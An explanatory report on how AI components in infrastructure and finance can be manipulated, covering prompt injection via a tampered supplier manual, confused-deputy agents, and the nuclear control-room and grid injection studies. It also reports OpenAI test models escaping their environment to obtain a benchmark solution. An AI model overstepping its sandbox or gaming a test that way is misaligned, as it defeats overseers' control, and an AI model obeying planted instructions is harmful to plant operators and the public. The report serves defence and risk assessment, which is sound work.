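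Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem. When Wang and Saxena added some of their strongest false reports to an ordinary news feed, the reports changed between 46% and 72% of decisions across four models from three companies. The test covered only three stocks, but it suggests that a shared news source can be as risky as a shared model.

Payment systems have a similar weakness and fewer ways to reverse the damage. If 20 banks as large as the one in the earlier example used the same fraud model, one bad update could block 4 million payments in a day. Customers who tried another bank might find the same fault there.

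### How central banks rate the danger

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, has repeatedly warned about institutions relying on the same few outside providers. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025), a legal summary, describes this concern. Finadium's *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates* reports that the board had earlier also listed correlated markets, cyber risk and faulty models. The board added that existing financial rules already address many of these weaknesses.

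In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament that it was running scenarios and simulations of AI risks, with a focus on herding, in which many trading agents make the same trade at once (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). It rejected a parliamentary committee's claim that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

Manipulated models have not been a leading concern in official warnings. In July 2026 the Bank's main concerns about AI were a possible stock market bubble, weaker cybersecurity and the debts of AI companies, as Taaffe-Maguire (2026) reported in *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*. The following month the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned the G20 governments about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*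 (2026) describes similar concerns among US and Canadian regulators about share valuations, borrowing by small investors and cyber weaknesses. At least part of the cyber concern is about attackers who use AI rather than attacks on a bank's own models.

The experiments on trading agents somewhat support the view that the risk is limited for now, since a single false report usually cost an account little or nothing. They don't establish how large the risk is for whole markets, which depends on how many firms use the same models and news feeds. Regulators don't yet have good figures for that. In October 2025 the FSB described regulators' monitoring of AI risks as still at an "early stage", according to The Star's *AI's growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025).

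## What changes when the AI is a language-model agent?

A demand-forecasting model takes a fixed list of numbers and returns a forecast, whereas a language-model agent reads text from many sources and chooses what to do next. If an engineer asks an agent why a boiler is burning more fuel than last month, the model writes a request to search the maintenance log. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the results to the model as text. The model may then open a supplier's manual, look up past pressure readings and draft a work order. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit.

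A language-model agent gives an attacker more ways in. Anyone who can write a log entry, support ticket or manual that the agent reads can insert a false instruction in plain English, so they don't need the model's weights or thousands of test queries. An attack can also cause more kinds of harm. A compromised forecasting model can only produce a wrong forecast, but a compromised agent can misuse any of its tools, which might include one that sends commands to a controller.

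The 2026 review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* describes power-system research as moving from forecasting and control models towards agents that look up information about the grid, run engineering software and coordinate multi-step tasks. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists five published systems that use language models in grid work. Four can carry out actions, and the descriptions of three of these mention no fixed check on an action's physical consequences before it goes ahead. The list doesn't show that any utility runs these systems.

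### A planted instruction in a supplier's manual

Suppose a maintenance agent looks after the steam boiler from the first section, which normally runs at 10 bar and has a safety system that cuts the fuel at 12 bar. An attacker has altered a supplier's manual to recommend 11.5 bar after a certain part is replaced. After a crew replaces the part, the agent reads the manual and proposes a new set point of 11.5 bar.

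The plant might have rejected the manual before the agent saw it, for example because it lacked the supplier's digital signature. A signature check stops a forged manual, but not one that the attacker altered at the supplier before it was signed.

The agent's permissions then limit what an attacker can do. If the agent can read documents and draft work orders but has no password for the controllers, the wrong setting appears only in a draft. If it can write set points itself, the plant depends on whatever checks the command before it reaches the controller. A simple program could compare the proposed setting with a range approved by engineers, such as 9 to 10.5 bar, and reject 11.5 whatever reason the agent gave. It would still accept 10.4, which is within the range but might waste fuel.

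An engineer reviewing the work order might notice the unusual figure. But the agent will probably cite the manual, and an engineer who checks it will find 11.5 bar there too. The review works only if the engineer compares the figure with something the attacker couldn't alter, such as a paper copy of the boiler's original design documents.

If the setting gets past all of these, the safety system won't react, because 11.5 bar is below its limit. The boiler would then run with a margin of 0.5 bar instead of 2, so an ordinary fluctuation could trigger a shutdown. The likely result is a loss of heating rather than a burst boiler.

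Range checks are less useful when a command has no number to check. Rafy gives the example of a tampered work order that tells an agent to disconnect a heavily loaded power line to clear a fault code. The command has the correct format and names a real line, but carrying it out could cut off part of the grid or overload other lines.

### Excess permissions

An agent often has permissions that the people whose text it reads do not. If one of them gets the agent to do something they are not allowed to do themselves, security specialists call the agent a "confused deputy". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote together, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has write access to all of a company's computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install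 a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting evidence that the employee was not authorized to delete.

In another example from the guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by an AI purchasing agent and so gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, the attacker's actions look like a trusted agent's usual work, which delays detection.

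The guidance recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, checking those permissions at every action instead of once at start-up, and separating agents that read from agents that act. At the boiler, one agent could read suppliers' manuals while another, which never sees them, changes settings. This would help only if the first agent could pass on very little, such as a number within the approved range, because free text could carry the planted instruction. Similarly, CISA recommends that the plant send data out to the AI system without giving that system a permanent network connection back in.

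An agent's formal permissions also depend on the software that enforces them, so they may not be the limit of what it can do. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that OpenAI models under test had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the solution to a benchmark. No attacker had prompted them. OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off, but the models escaped the test environment partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

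### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers largely solved by having programs send commands separately from the data they apply to. If a customer types a command into the box for their name, the database stores it as text and doesn't run it.

A language model has no such separation. It receives the operator's rules, the engineer's request and the supplier's manual as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes this blurred boundary between data and instructions as the essence of prompt injection, and Rafy calls separating the two an unresolved problem. Developers can train a model to give the operator's rules priority over other text, but Rafy cites research in which carefully written prompts overcame this training.

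Maintenance work makes the problem harder because the agent is supposed to follow the instructions in manuals, so it can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. An attacker may only need to put a wrong figure in a table, rather than tell the model to disregard its rules. Similarly, in the tests on trading agents, fabricated news changed far more decisions than injected commands did.

Filters that search for suspicious wording catch some attacks. In Rafy's simulation, a filter that looked for four telltale markers stopped about half of 421 unsafe commands. A random generator, not a language model, proposed those commands, and Rafy chose both the attack styles and the filter. The result illustrates how a filter can fail but doesn't measure how often filters would fail. The five-country guidance says that controls on an agent's input can "partially mitigate" the common risks.

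If a plant doesn't give an agent a password for the controllers, the agent can't change a set point directly, even if a document deceives it. The agent could still persuade a person to make the change.

### A simulated nuclear control room

Few published studies have tested language-model agents under attack in an industrial setting. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) examines models that turn existing industrial documents into compliance paperwork, and it found no earlier literature directly on how injection attacks could affect such documents. A false statement in a specification could end up in a new certificate that engineers then trust. Two other 2026 studies measured how agents respond when someone tries to mislead them during operations.

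*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulated the control room of a nuclear power plant. Five agents running the same model acted as the senior operator, the reactor, turbine and field operators, and a safety adviser. The attacker, another language model, could send up to ten messages per session, posing, for example, as a regulator, a manager or a supplier with a revised procedure. It saw a summary of each message's effect before writing the next. An attack succeeded if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions.

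Attacks succeeded in 23.7% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models. False claims of authority worked best, with success rates of 38% and 54%. Lee and colleagues also tested ten optional guardrails, including a two-person rule for important actions and a check on the sender's signature. With all ten switched on, the success rate fell from 27.1% to 20.2% against GPT-5.4-mini. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 it rose from 36.4% to 38.5%, which could be chance.

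The safety adviser's effect also depended on the model. With the plant running normally and all the guardrails on, adding the adviser cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8% to 1.4%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 33.3% to 43.1%, and in the logs its adviser approved many false claims of authority that the GPT adviser had vetoed. With only 72 sessions in each setting, the rise for Claude could also be due to chance, but the fall for GPT is too large for that. An operator that tested this safeguard with one model and then switched to another could lose most of its protection without changing anything else.

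Lee and colleagues then replayed 149 recorded attacks against these two models and two others. Each model lost a safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions. These rates are lower, probably in part because recorded attacks can't adapt to a model's replies. Fifty of the attacks defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. Requiring several different models to agree before an action goes ahead might therefore block many attacks. However, it would also block some legitimate actions, and an attacker could learn to write messages that fool every model.

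The plant was a simplified text simulation, and a small program stood in for the people who approve important actions. The results show that persistent messages can mislead a team of agents, but not how likely an accident is at a real reactor.

### A simulated local grid

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested a more routine decision. On sunny days, solar plants push up the voltage on local power lines, so the grid operator limits how much power they may export. In the simulation, the agent receives a request to raise the limit for a group of solar plants and has to judge whether the voltage would stay within 5% of its normal value. It can consult an estimate of the grid's state, a computer model of the grid and readings from customers' smart meters. It can then approve all or part of the request, reject it or refer it to a person. Xia used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet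 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

In the attacks, false readings from the solar plants made unsafe requests look safe. A simple program that trusted the state estimate approved all 29 unsafe requests. Xia had predicted that the agents would fail the same way, but they consulted the smart meters in at least 89% of runs, and none of their decisions pushed the voltage over the limit.

Xia then added a note from the company managing the solar plants saying that no verification was required. Haiku approved two of the 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none.

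The agents also made errors when no one was attacking them. Local lines often have three live wires, called phases, and the operator's records sometimes list a solar plant on the wrong one. With these errors, Haiku's decisions broke the voltage limit in 4 of 23 unsafe cases, Sonnet's in 1 and Opus's in none. When all the data were accurate, the agents were too cautious. They allowed only 68% to 76% of the extra export that would have been safe, so some solar power would have been wasted.

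Writing the checking rules into the agents' instructions didn't clearly help. With the same record errors, violations changed from 4, 1 and 0 to 1, 4 and 2, differences that could easily be due to chance. A separate program that had to approve every action was more reliable. It recalculated the voltage from smart-meter readings and could test a request by carrying out part of it first. Under attack, it let through none of 261 unsafe requests, including those with the planted note. With the record errors, it let through one of 69.

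The program provided that protection by using separate evidence. In tests with no language model, a conventional check that used the same false readings as the requests approved 95% of the unsafe ones, while the smart-meter check approved about 3%. Attacks designed against the smart-meter check got 20% of unsafe requests past it. Rafy found a related weakness in an outside check that simulates each command before releasing it. The check stopped every unsafe command when its model of the grid was exact, but accepted 30% of them when the lines could carry 20% less power than the model assumed. An agent and a check that rely on the same wrong information can fail together, which is called a common-cause failure.

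In another test, Xia offered the checking program to Haiku and Sonnet as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in 100%. Requiring the program's approval didn't reduce violations, because the remaining violations came from errors in the program itself.

| Test | Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear control room, up to ten messages | GPT-5.4-mini | No optional guardrails | 27.1% |
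| Nuclear control room, up to ten messages | GPT-5.4-mini | Ten guardrails | 20.2% |
| Nuclear control room, up to ten messages | Claude Haiku 4.5 | No optional guardrails | 36.4% |
| Nuclear control room, up to ten messages | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ten guardrails | 38.5% |
| Local grid, false readings and one planted note | Claude Haiku 5.5 | No outside check | 2 of 29 (7%) |
| Local grid, false readings and one planted note | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No outside check | 1 of 29 (3%) |
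| Local grid, false readings and one planted note | Claude Opus 5.5 | No outside check | 0 of 29 |
| Local grid, false readings and one planted note | All three | Smart-meter check | 0 of 87 |

The lower rates on the local grid don't prove that newer models resist injection much better. The attacker in the control room could try ten messages and learn from each, while the note on the grid never changed. The samples are also small. If a note worked 10% of the time, 29 attempts in a row would still fail about 5% of the time. Neither study tested a large model against an attacker who rewrites each message after seeing the reply.

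A low success rate is also less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each planted note works 3% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who plants 50 notes has a 78% chance of at least one success. But planting more notes gives staff more chances to find one.

The harm in the grid test was mild, since the unsafe requests would have raised the voltage to at most 6.5% above normal, and the limit is 5%. Xia's results are therefore better evidence of how often agents approve a bad request than of how much damage they could do.

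Neither study asked a model to write a program for a PLC, where an error might go unnoticed for years until an unusual condition triggers it. CISA expects more devices to include AI for "engineering and modifying control". Where AI changes control logic, CISA recommends safety thresholds or independent sensors that prompt a person to get involved.

### Should language models make safety decisions?

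CISA's joint guidance states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". It gives this advice because the models are unreliable and, in particular, tend to hallucinate (produce plausible but false information). The guidance lists prompt injection separately, as a cybersecurity risk, so even a perfect defence against injection would not resolve the concern about reliability.

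CISA uses "safety" to mean physical safety. Deciding whether a boiler may run with a faulty shut-off valve is clearly a safety decision, while summarising its manual is not. Many maintenance tasks are harder to classify. An agent that postpones an inspection to save money may not seem to be making a safety decision, but the delay could let a crack grow.

The later five-country guidance on agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is also restrictive and says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It covers introducing agents into IT environments, including those of infrastructure operators, and refers readers to the earlier CISA guidance for advice on governing AI in OT. For high-stakes actions, it recommends both human approval and agreement among several agents. The control-room results suggest that such agreement adds little assurance if all the agents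 run the same model.

Supporters of wider use point to the limits of existing methods. In their concept note for NIST, Sheh and Stanley argue that demand for safety, reliability and capacity will make infrastructure increasingly rely on AI. They want operators to be more confident about deploying agents, with safeguards such as tested guardrails and controllers that bring equipment to a safe state. Xia's results give this view some support because the agents noticed contradictions that a simple automatic program missed. The control-system suppliers cited in the first section are more cautious and want a person to make the final decision.

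These positions are compatible for many tasks. An agent could investigate a fault and propose a repair while a conventional safety system still controls plant shutdown. Xia's experiments support this arrangement more than they support letting an agent make the final safety decision, because even the agents that checked their evidence carefully made errors when the records were wrong.

The disagreement is sharper over agents that act during an emergency. Sheh and Stanley's examples include an agent that responds to cyberattacks autonomously. On an office network, such an agent might disconnect a laptop by mistake, and someone might lose an afternoon's work. In a waterworks, disconnecting a controller could leave a pump unsupervised, and an attacker could try to provoke that response with a false alarm. Waiting for a person's approval would reduce that danger but give a real intruder more time.

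## Has this happened, and how likely is it?

As of 7 October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker causing harm by manipulating an AI component that controls infrastructure. Official advisories and industry reviews from 2026 describe many attacks on pumps, valves, fuel gauges and trains, but these attacks targeted conventional equipment. Specialised collections such as the AI Incident Database, which gathers public reports of harm involving AI, may still hold a lesser-known case.

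Lists of "AI incidents" can also mislead because they mix attacks on AI with attacks that use it. One entry in the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026), concerns attackers who used AI to write their tools and aimed them at ordinary PLCs.

Public reporting of these attacks is slow and incomplete. *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026), by the security company Kaspersky's ICS CERT team, includes a failed attack on a Swedish power plant in spring 2025 that the government disclosed about a year later, and breaches of water plants in five Polish towns in 2025 that Poland's security agency disclosed in May 2026. Control Global's *There have been many publicly documented control system cyberattacks* describes a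 poultry plant where a cleaning company's former technician altered chemical levels and disabled safety alarms in August 2023. The indictment became public more than a year and a half later.

Attacks on models are probably even harder to find in the record, because they can look like ordinary model errors. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence that nobody has caused a major disaster this way, but weak evidence that nobody has tried.

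### Damage from false commands and readings

Attacks on conventional control systems show that false commands and readings can do serious harm. These are the best-known older cases:

| Attack | False commands or readings | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Harmful speeds for uranium centrifuges, with normal readings on the operators' screens | Damage to about 1,000 centrifuges, by outside estimates |
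| Ukraine, December 2015 | Commands that disconnected substations | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Commands that disconnected a transmission substation near Kyiv | Loss of about a fifth of the city's power for about an hour |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Altered instructions in a petrochemical plant's safety controllers | Plant shutdown; no injuries |

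Stuxnet showed operators false readings, so they had no reason to intervene while the centrifuges wore out. In Ukraine in 2015, crews restored power partly by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, so a utility whose staff no longer knew how to do this might have needed longer. The attackers apparently caused the Triton shutdown by mistake. If they had taken over the safety controllers unnoticed, the plant would have lost its last automatic protection, so the attack could have been far more severe than it was.

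The recently discovered program fast16 is a closer precedent for an attack on advisory AI, although it dates from 2005 and its targets involved no machine learning. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, it corrupted the results of engineering simulations and never touched any machinery. Some of its changes took effect only in simulations of certain explosions. Engineers received wrong answers with no sign of a problem. A backdoor in a forecasting model would work similarly. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) infers that someone used fast16 in practice, because its developers kept adapting it to new versions of the software, but nobody has shown what effect it had.

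More recent attacks have had a wide range of effects. An intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed the compressors in a refrigeration system by changing valve settings, and engineers took most of a week to repair the damage. In April 2026 a student in Taiwan stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by broadcasting a false alarm over the radio. In the United States, attackers changed the fuel levels shown on operators' displays, but officials reported no physical damage.

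An attacker who falsifies industrial data could deceive an AI component without knowing it was there. The World Economic Forum (2026) summarises an April advisory in which US agencies reported that attackers had manipulated data on industrial control displays. Several incidents in the advisory disrupted operations and cost money. A model that took its inputs from the same SCADA software might have received the same false numbers.

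### How often do attacks have physical effects?

Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) counted 57 publicly recorded cyber incidents with physical effects in heavy industry and critical infrastructure in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Waterfall sells security products for industrial systems. Kaspersky counted 163 incidents in the second quarter of 2026 alone, but its count covers any incident that an industrial organisation confirmed, including ransomware on office computers.

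The total also depends on what counts as a physical effect. In June 2026 an attack on the Australian producer Mackay Sugar stopped milling at two sites, and all three of its mills were running again only by 26 June. The company reported an intrusion in its business IT, but there was no report of a false command to a machine. Such a case belongs in a count of costly disruptions but provides little evidence about how often attackers manipulate controls.

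The drop in 2025 may not have continued. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that over six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* mentions a July attack on the control systems of 30 community water systems in Minnesota. If all 30 suffered physical effects, counting them as 30 attacks instead of one would add 29 to the year's total, about half of Waterfall's figure for 2025.

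### What AI has changed for attackers

The best-documented case of attackers using AI against infrastructure is an intrusion at the water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown attacker entered its business network in January 2026, during a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* found that the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and had relied on Anthropic's Claude to plan and carry out much of the work. Claude identified a server as a gateway to the plant's control systems and a valuable target, then prepared a list of likely passwords. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

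Dragos, which sells OT security, found no new technique for attacking industrial equipment in this case. It says the AI mainly saved the attacker time and helped them notice the control systems. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used its GPT-4.1 model to analyse and summarise stolen material, and that it had banned the accounts involved (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*).

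NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026) warns that attackers are using AI-generated programs, disguised as monitoring tools, to explore industrial controllers in the United States and develop ways to attack them. Safety controllers are among the targets. The attackers have also written data to controllers, possibly to test their tools or prepare for later disruption. The five US agencies say AI has "dramatically" reduced the skill and time needed, but they publish no measurements of the reduction.

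The agencies' advisory lists equipment damage and safety incidents only as possible consequences, but some accounts of the warning claim more. TechRadar's headline says hackers are using the malware to "hit" US infrastructure on an unprecedented scale, and the OECD's entry says the attacks have already led to significant harm. A summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destruction.

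Tests of what AI can do for an attacker have given mixed results. The consultancy Booz Allen built an isolated mock factory with real controllers and hundreds of other devices. It gave AI models the network's address ranges but no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight objectives, and in one run they got from the network's edge into the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the final test, a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it. The models needed a person's approval before causing any physical action.

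Some defences slowed the models down. A controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented the models from starting a motor remotely. The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own communication methods, so a factory that had changed its passwords might have been a harder target. The models achieved all eight objectives, but their success rate can't be worked out from the published account, which doesn't give the number of attempts they needed. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject, as its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises the company's services to infrastructure operators.

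Frenos, another security company, tested how well AI models plan attacks rather than how well they carry them out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that three leading commercial models produced workable plans against simulated water and power systems in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Among models that anyone can download, the best American one succeeded in 5.2% of attempts and the best foreign one in 36.2%. Frenos supplied the information about the targets. It acknowledged that the plans sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have, so these rates don't measure how likely an attack on a real plant is to succeed.

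The UK government's AI Security Institute study *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives a less dramatic picture. It compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On a simulated industrial control system, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the attack's seven steps, and never more than three. They did much better on a simulated company network, where the attack had 32 steps. With the same computing budget, the average on that network rose from 1.7 steps for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. Increasing the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59%.

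These results can't be compared directly with Booz Allen's because the targets and objectives were different, and Booz Allen may have used newer models. But the Institute doesn't sell security services to plant operators. Its results suggest that in early 2026 AI could help an attacker much more on an office network than among industrial controllers, which fits what happened in Monterrey.

AI can save skilled people time even when it can't complete an attack alone. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that in summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to reconstruct attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers had first built tools for Claude to use, and the account comes from Claude's developer.

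In another test, the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one PLC model to another. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) reports that the work needed significant human guidance and that the test destroyed hardware by accident. An attacker who understands little about the equipment could therefore cause damage, though perhaps not the damage they intended.

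### Is knowledge of the plant the main obstacle?

Many control systems are easy to reach, yet serious damage is rare. One explanation is that few attackers know what to do once they get in. Kaspersky's review describes many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy", in contrast to Stuxnet and fast16, whose makers understood the physical processes they were disrupting. Help Net Security extends this point, arguing that knowledge of the process, not access, is the "scarce ingredient".

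Two attacks in Israel illustrate the argument. The intruder at the food producer knew, or found out, which valve settings would wreck a compressor. ZionSiphon, a program aimed at water treatment and desalination plants, contained working code for spreading itself, but an error made it delete itself before doing anything. Even without that error, its main sabotage function would only have added text to a settings file.

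Process knowledge isn't always necessary, though. The student in Taiwan needed to know how the railway's radio system worked but little about running trains, because the railway's own emergency procedures caused the disruption. Process knowledge doesn't guarantee success either. The makers of Triton had studied an unusual safety system and still shut the plant down by mistake. The argument is strongest for lasting damage to equipment and weakest for disruption, which may require only a false alarm or a stop command.

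Kaspersky expects AI to make up for attackers' lack of knowledge before long. It says industrial companies are using public AI models for more and more OT tasks, and the models are accumulating knowledge that attackers will eventually exploit. This prediction partly depends on whether AI companies train their models on what those customers submit. Gartner analyst Katell Thielemann gives a simpler reason in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*: AI can already read technical drawings and process manuals from public sources, which could help a determined attacker learn how a plant works.

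*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argued that using machine learning to model an industrial process would help skilled attackers but not less sophisticated ones. The Monterrey case partly contradicts this, because Claude supplied knowledge of industrial networks that the attacker seemed to lack.

But Monterrey doesn't show that AI can replace process knowledge. An attacker who recognises a gateway knows where the control system is, but not which command would damage the plant behind it. Booz Allen's test comes closer to showing this, because one model worked out from network traffic that a device was critical to safety, but moving a robotic arm takes little understanding of a process. An attacker with weeks of undetected access might learn by trial and error, as the AI program in the mixing-plant experiment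 did, but mistakes at a real plant could get them detected.

An attacker who wants to exploit an AI component has to understand the plant as well as the model. They need to know that the battery's forecast is worth falsifying, and on which evening to do it. The operator's own AI might make this easier, because an intruder who gained access to a maintenance agent could find manuals and past readings in one place, along with a model that can explain them.

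### Why past counts are a poor guide

Even if no one has confirmed an attack on an AI component that controls infrastructure, the likelihood of one may not be close to zero. Suppose 1,000 closed-loop AI components have each run for a year with no known attack. If each had a 0.3% chance of being successfully attacked that year, and the attacks were independent, the chance of seeing none would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The record therefore makes yearly rates much above 0.3% unlikely, but a rate of 0.2% would produce no attacks about 13% of the time.

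If the public learned of only one successful attack in five, the same record would be compatible with a true rate of 1.5%. In practice, nobody knows how many such components are running, so even this rough limit is uncertain.

Deliberate attacks also don't happen at a steady rate, as bearing failures might, because attackers choose their targets, copy methods that work and wait for a useful moment. On 22 December 2015 there was no publicly acknowledged case of a cyberattack causing a blackout, but one happened the next day. The assumption that incidents are independent also fails if many operators use a model from the same supplier.

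Counts of conventional attacks are still a useful check. They show that intruders reach industrial controls and that most incidents cause limited harm. But an average over all plants is a poor estimate of the risk at any one of them, so an assessor has to look at the conditions that would make an attack on that plant possible.

Exposure is the easiest of these to check. US officials found that attackers had reached fuel gauges over the internet because the gauges had no passwords. For an AI component, exposure also includes outside weather feeds, supplier updates and documents that an agent reads.

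Whether an attacker can get from an exposed point to the model or its inputs depends on the barriers in between. In Monterrey, the attacker controlled much of the business network but couldn't get past one password. The Taiwanese railway had reportedly not changed its radio settings in 19 years, which allowed the student to get past seven layers of verification. An assessor can test such barriers directly instead of inferring their strength from the absence of past attacks.

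Intent is harder to observe and can change within weeks. US agencies linked the attacks they reported in April 2026 to the conflict in the Middle East. A plant may therefore need a higher likelihood estimate during a war even if its equipment has not changed. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that organised criminals generally want money and have little interest in physical harm, while fear of retaliation restrains governments. But Dragos reports that several groups are now studying how to disrupt physical processes, which it interprets as preparation to act.

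In the UK tests, each generation of models outperformed the last, so an estimate that assumes attackers need a team of specialists can be out of date within months. But attackers with better tools won't necessarily target the AI component while controllers remain on the internet with default passwords. Protecting those controllers would make attacks on models relatively more attractive, as would giving agents more authority to act on outside documents.

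## What stops a false instruction from causing harm?

A false instruction usually has to get past several safeguards before it damages anything. Engineers call this arrangement layers of protection, because each layer should stop or limit the harm when the ones before it have failed. These are the usual barriers, roughly in the order that a false instruction meets them:

| Barrier | What it catches | How it fails |
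|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Readings that are out of range or contradict one another | The false data are consistent, or there is nothing to compare them with |
| Limits on the model's output | Settings outside a range that engineers approved | The setting is harmful but within the range |
| Operator approval | Advice that looks odd to an experienced person | The operator trusts the tool, has too many alarms or has too little time |
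| Controller limits | Commands that the equipment should never carry out | The attacker rewrites the controller's program |
| Protection relays and safety instrumented systems | Dangerous current, voltage or pressure | Their sensors, settings or logic are wrong |
| Manual operation | Automatic control that staff know has gone wrong | Too few people have the skills, or events move too fast |
| Network-wide reserves | The loss of one large plant or line | Several losses happen together |

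These barriers work well against a crude instruction. Suppose an attacker makes an AI component try to raise the boiler's set point from 10 bar to 14. A program that accepts only 9 to 10.5 bar would reject the change. Without that program, the operator would probably question the number, and the PLC may have its own upper limit. If all of these failed, the safety instrumented system would cut the fuel when the pressure reached 12 bar. The city would lose that boiler's heat until staff restarted it or drew more from the others.

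The battery in the earlier examples has less protection. A false forecast makes it discharge at 15:00 instead of 18:00, but the forecast looks plausible, 50 megawatts is within the battery's rating, and the current through its relays is normal. The barriers that protect equipment don't respond because no equipment is in danger. Unless a rule holds back some of the charge, only the input checks and the dispatcher can prevent the error, and only the grid's reserves can make up for it. An assessor therefore has to work out which barriers would respond to a particular false instruction, because the number of barriers at a site is a poor measure of its protection.

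Most of the barriers make harm less likely. Manual operation and reserves mainly make it less severe, as circuit breakers do in financial markets.

### Barriers that fail together

Several barriers protect much better than one only if they fail independently. Suppose the boiler's AI controller and its high-pressure check both read the same sensor, and an attacker freezes the reading at 9.6 bar. The controller keeps adding fuel to reach 10 bar, so the real pressure climbs past 12 bar. The check does nothing because the 9.6 bar reading is below its 12 bar limit.

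This is a common-cause failure, because one false number made both the controller and the check fail. Two checks that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred if they were independent, but might still miss one in ten if they read the same false sensor. Checking requests against separate smart-meter readings had a similar benefit in Xia's local-grid tests.

A safety system with its own sensor would cut the boiler's fuel. But a separate sensor adds less protection if both readings travel over the same network, or if one engineering computer can reprogram both controllers. The Triton attackers reached the safety controllers. A spring-loaded relief valve is harder to defeat remotely because it opens under pressure without software.

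Operators can also protect a few sensors especially well and use them to check the rest. Linda, Manic and McQueen (2012) designed and simulated such a method in *Improving Control System Cyber-State Awareness using Known Secure Sensor Measurements*. The protected sensor should be able to raise an alarm by itself, because if the plant takes a majority vote among three sensors, an attacker who controls two of them decides the result. However, a fault in the protected sensor can then cause a false alarm or an unnecessary shutdown.

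### What can an operator catch?

Operators come to rely on AI advice partly because good advice helps them. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested 47 people in the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. Participants with an AI recommendation system reported a lower workload and were more aware of what was happening in the plant. The experiment did not test whether people notice manipulated advice.

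People tend to accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues measured this tendency in a process-control simulation (*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, 2015). Participants used a diagnostic aid that gave perfect advice for several trials. Then the aid unexpectedly stopped working for one group and gave wrong advice to another. Both groups did worse, but wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more than missing advice did. An operator who suspects tampering may therefore do better to switch the aid off than to keep consulting it.

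Wickens and colleagues recommend that such aids show when they are less confident. That should help with ordinary errors, but an attacker may be able to make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

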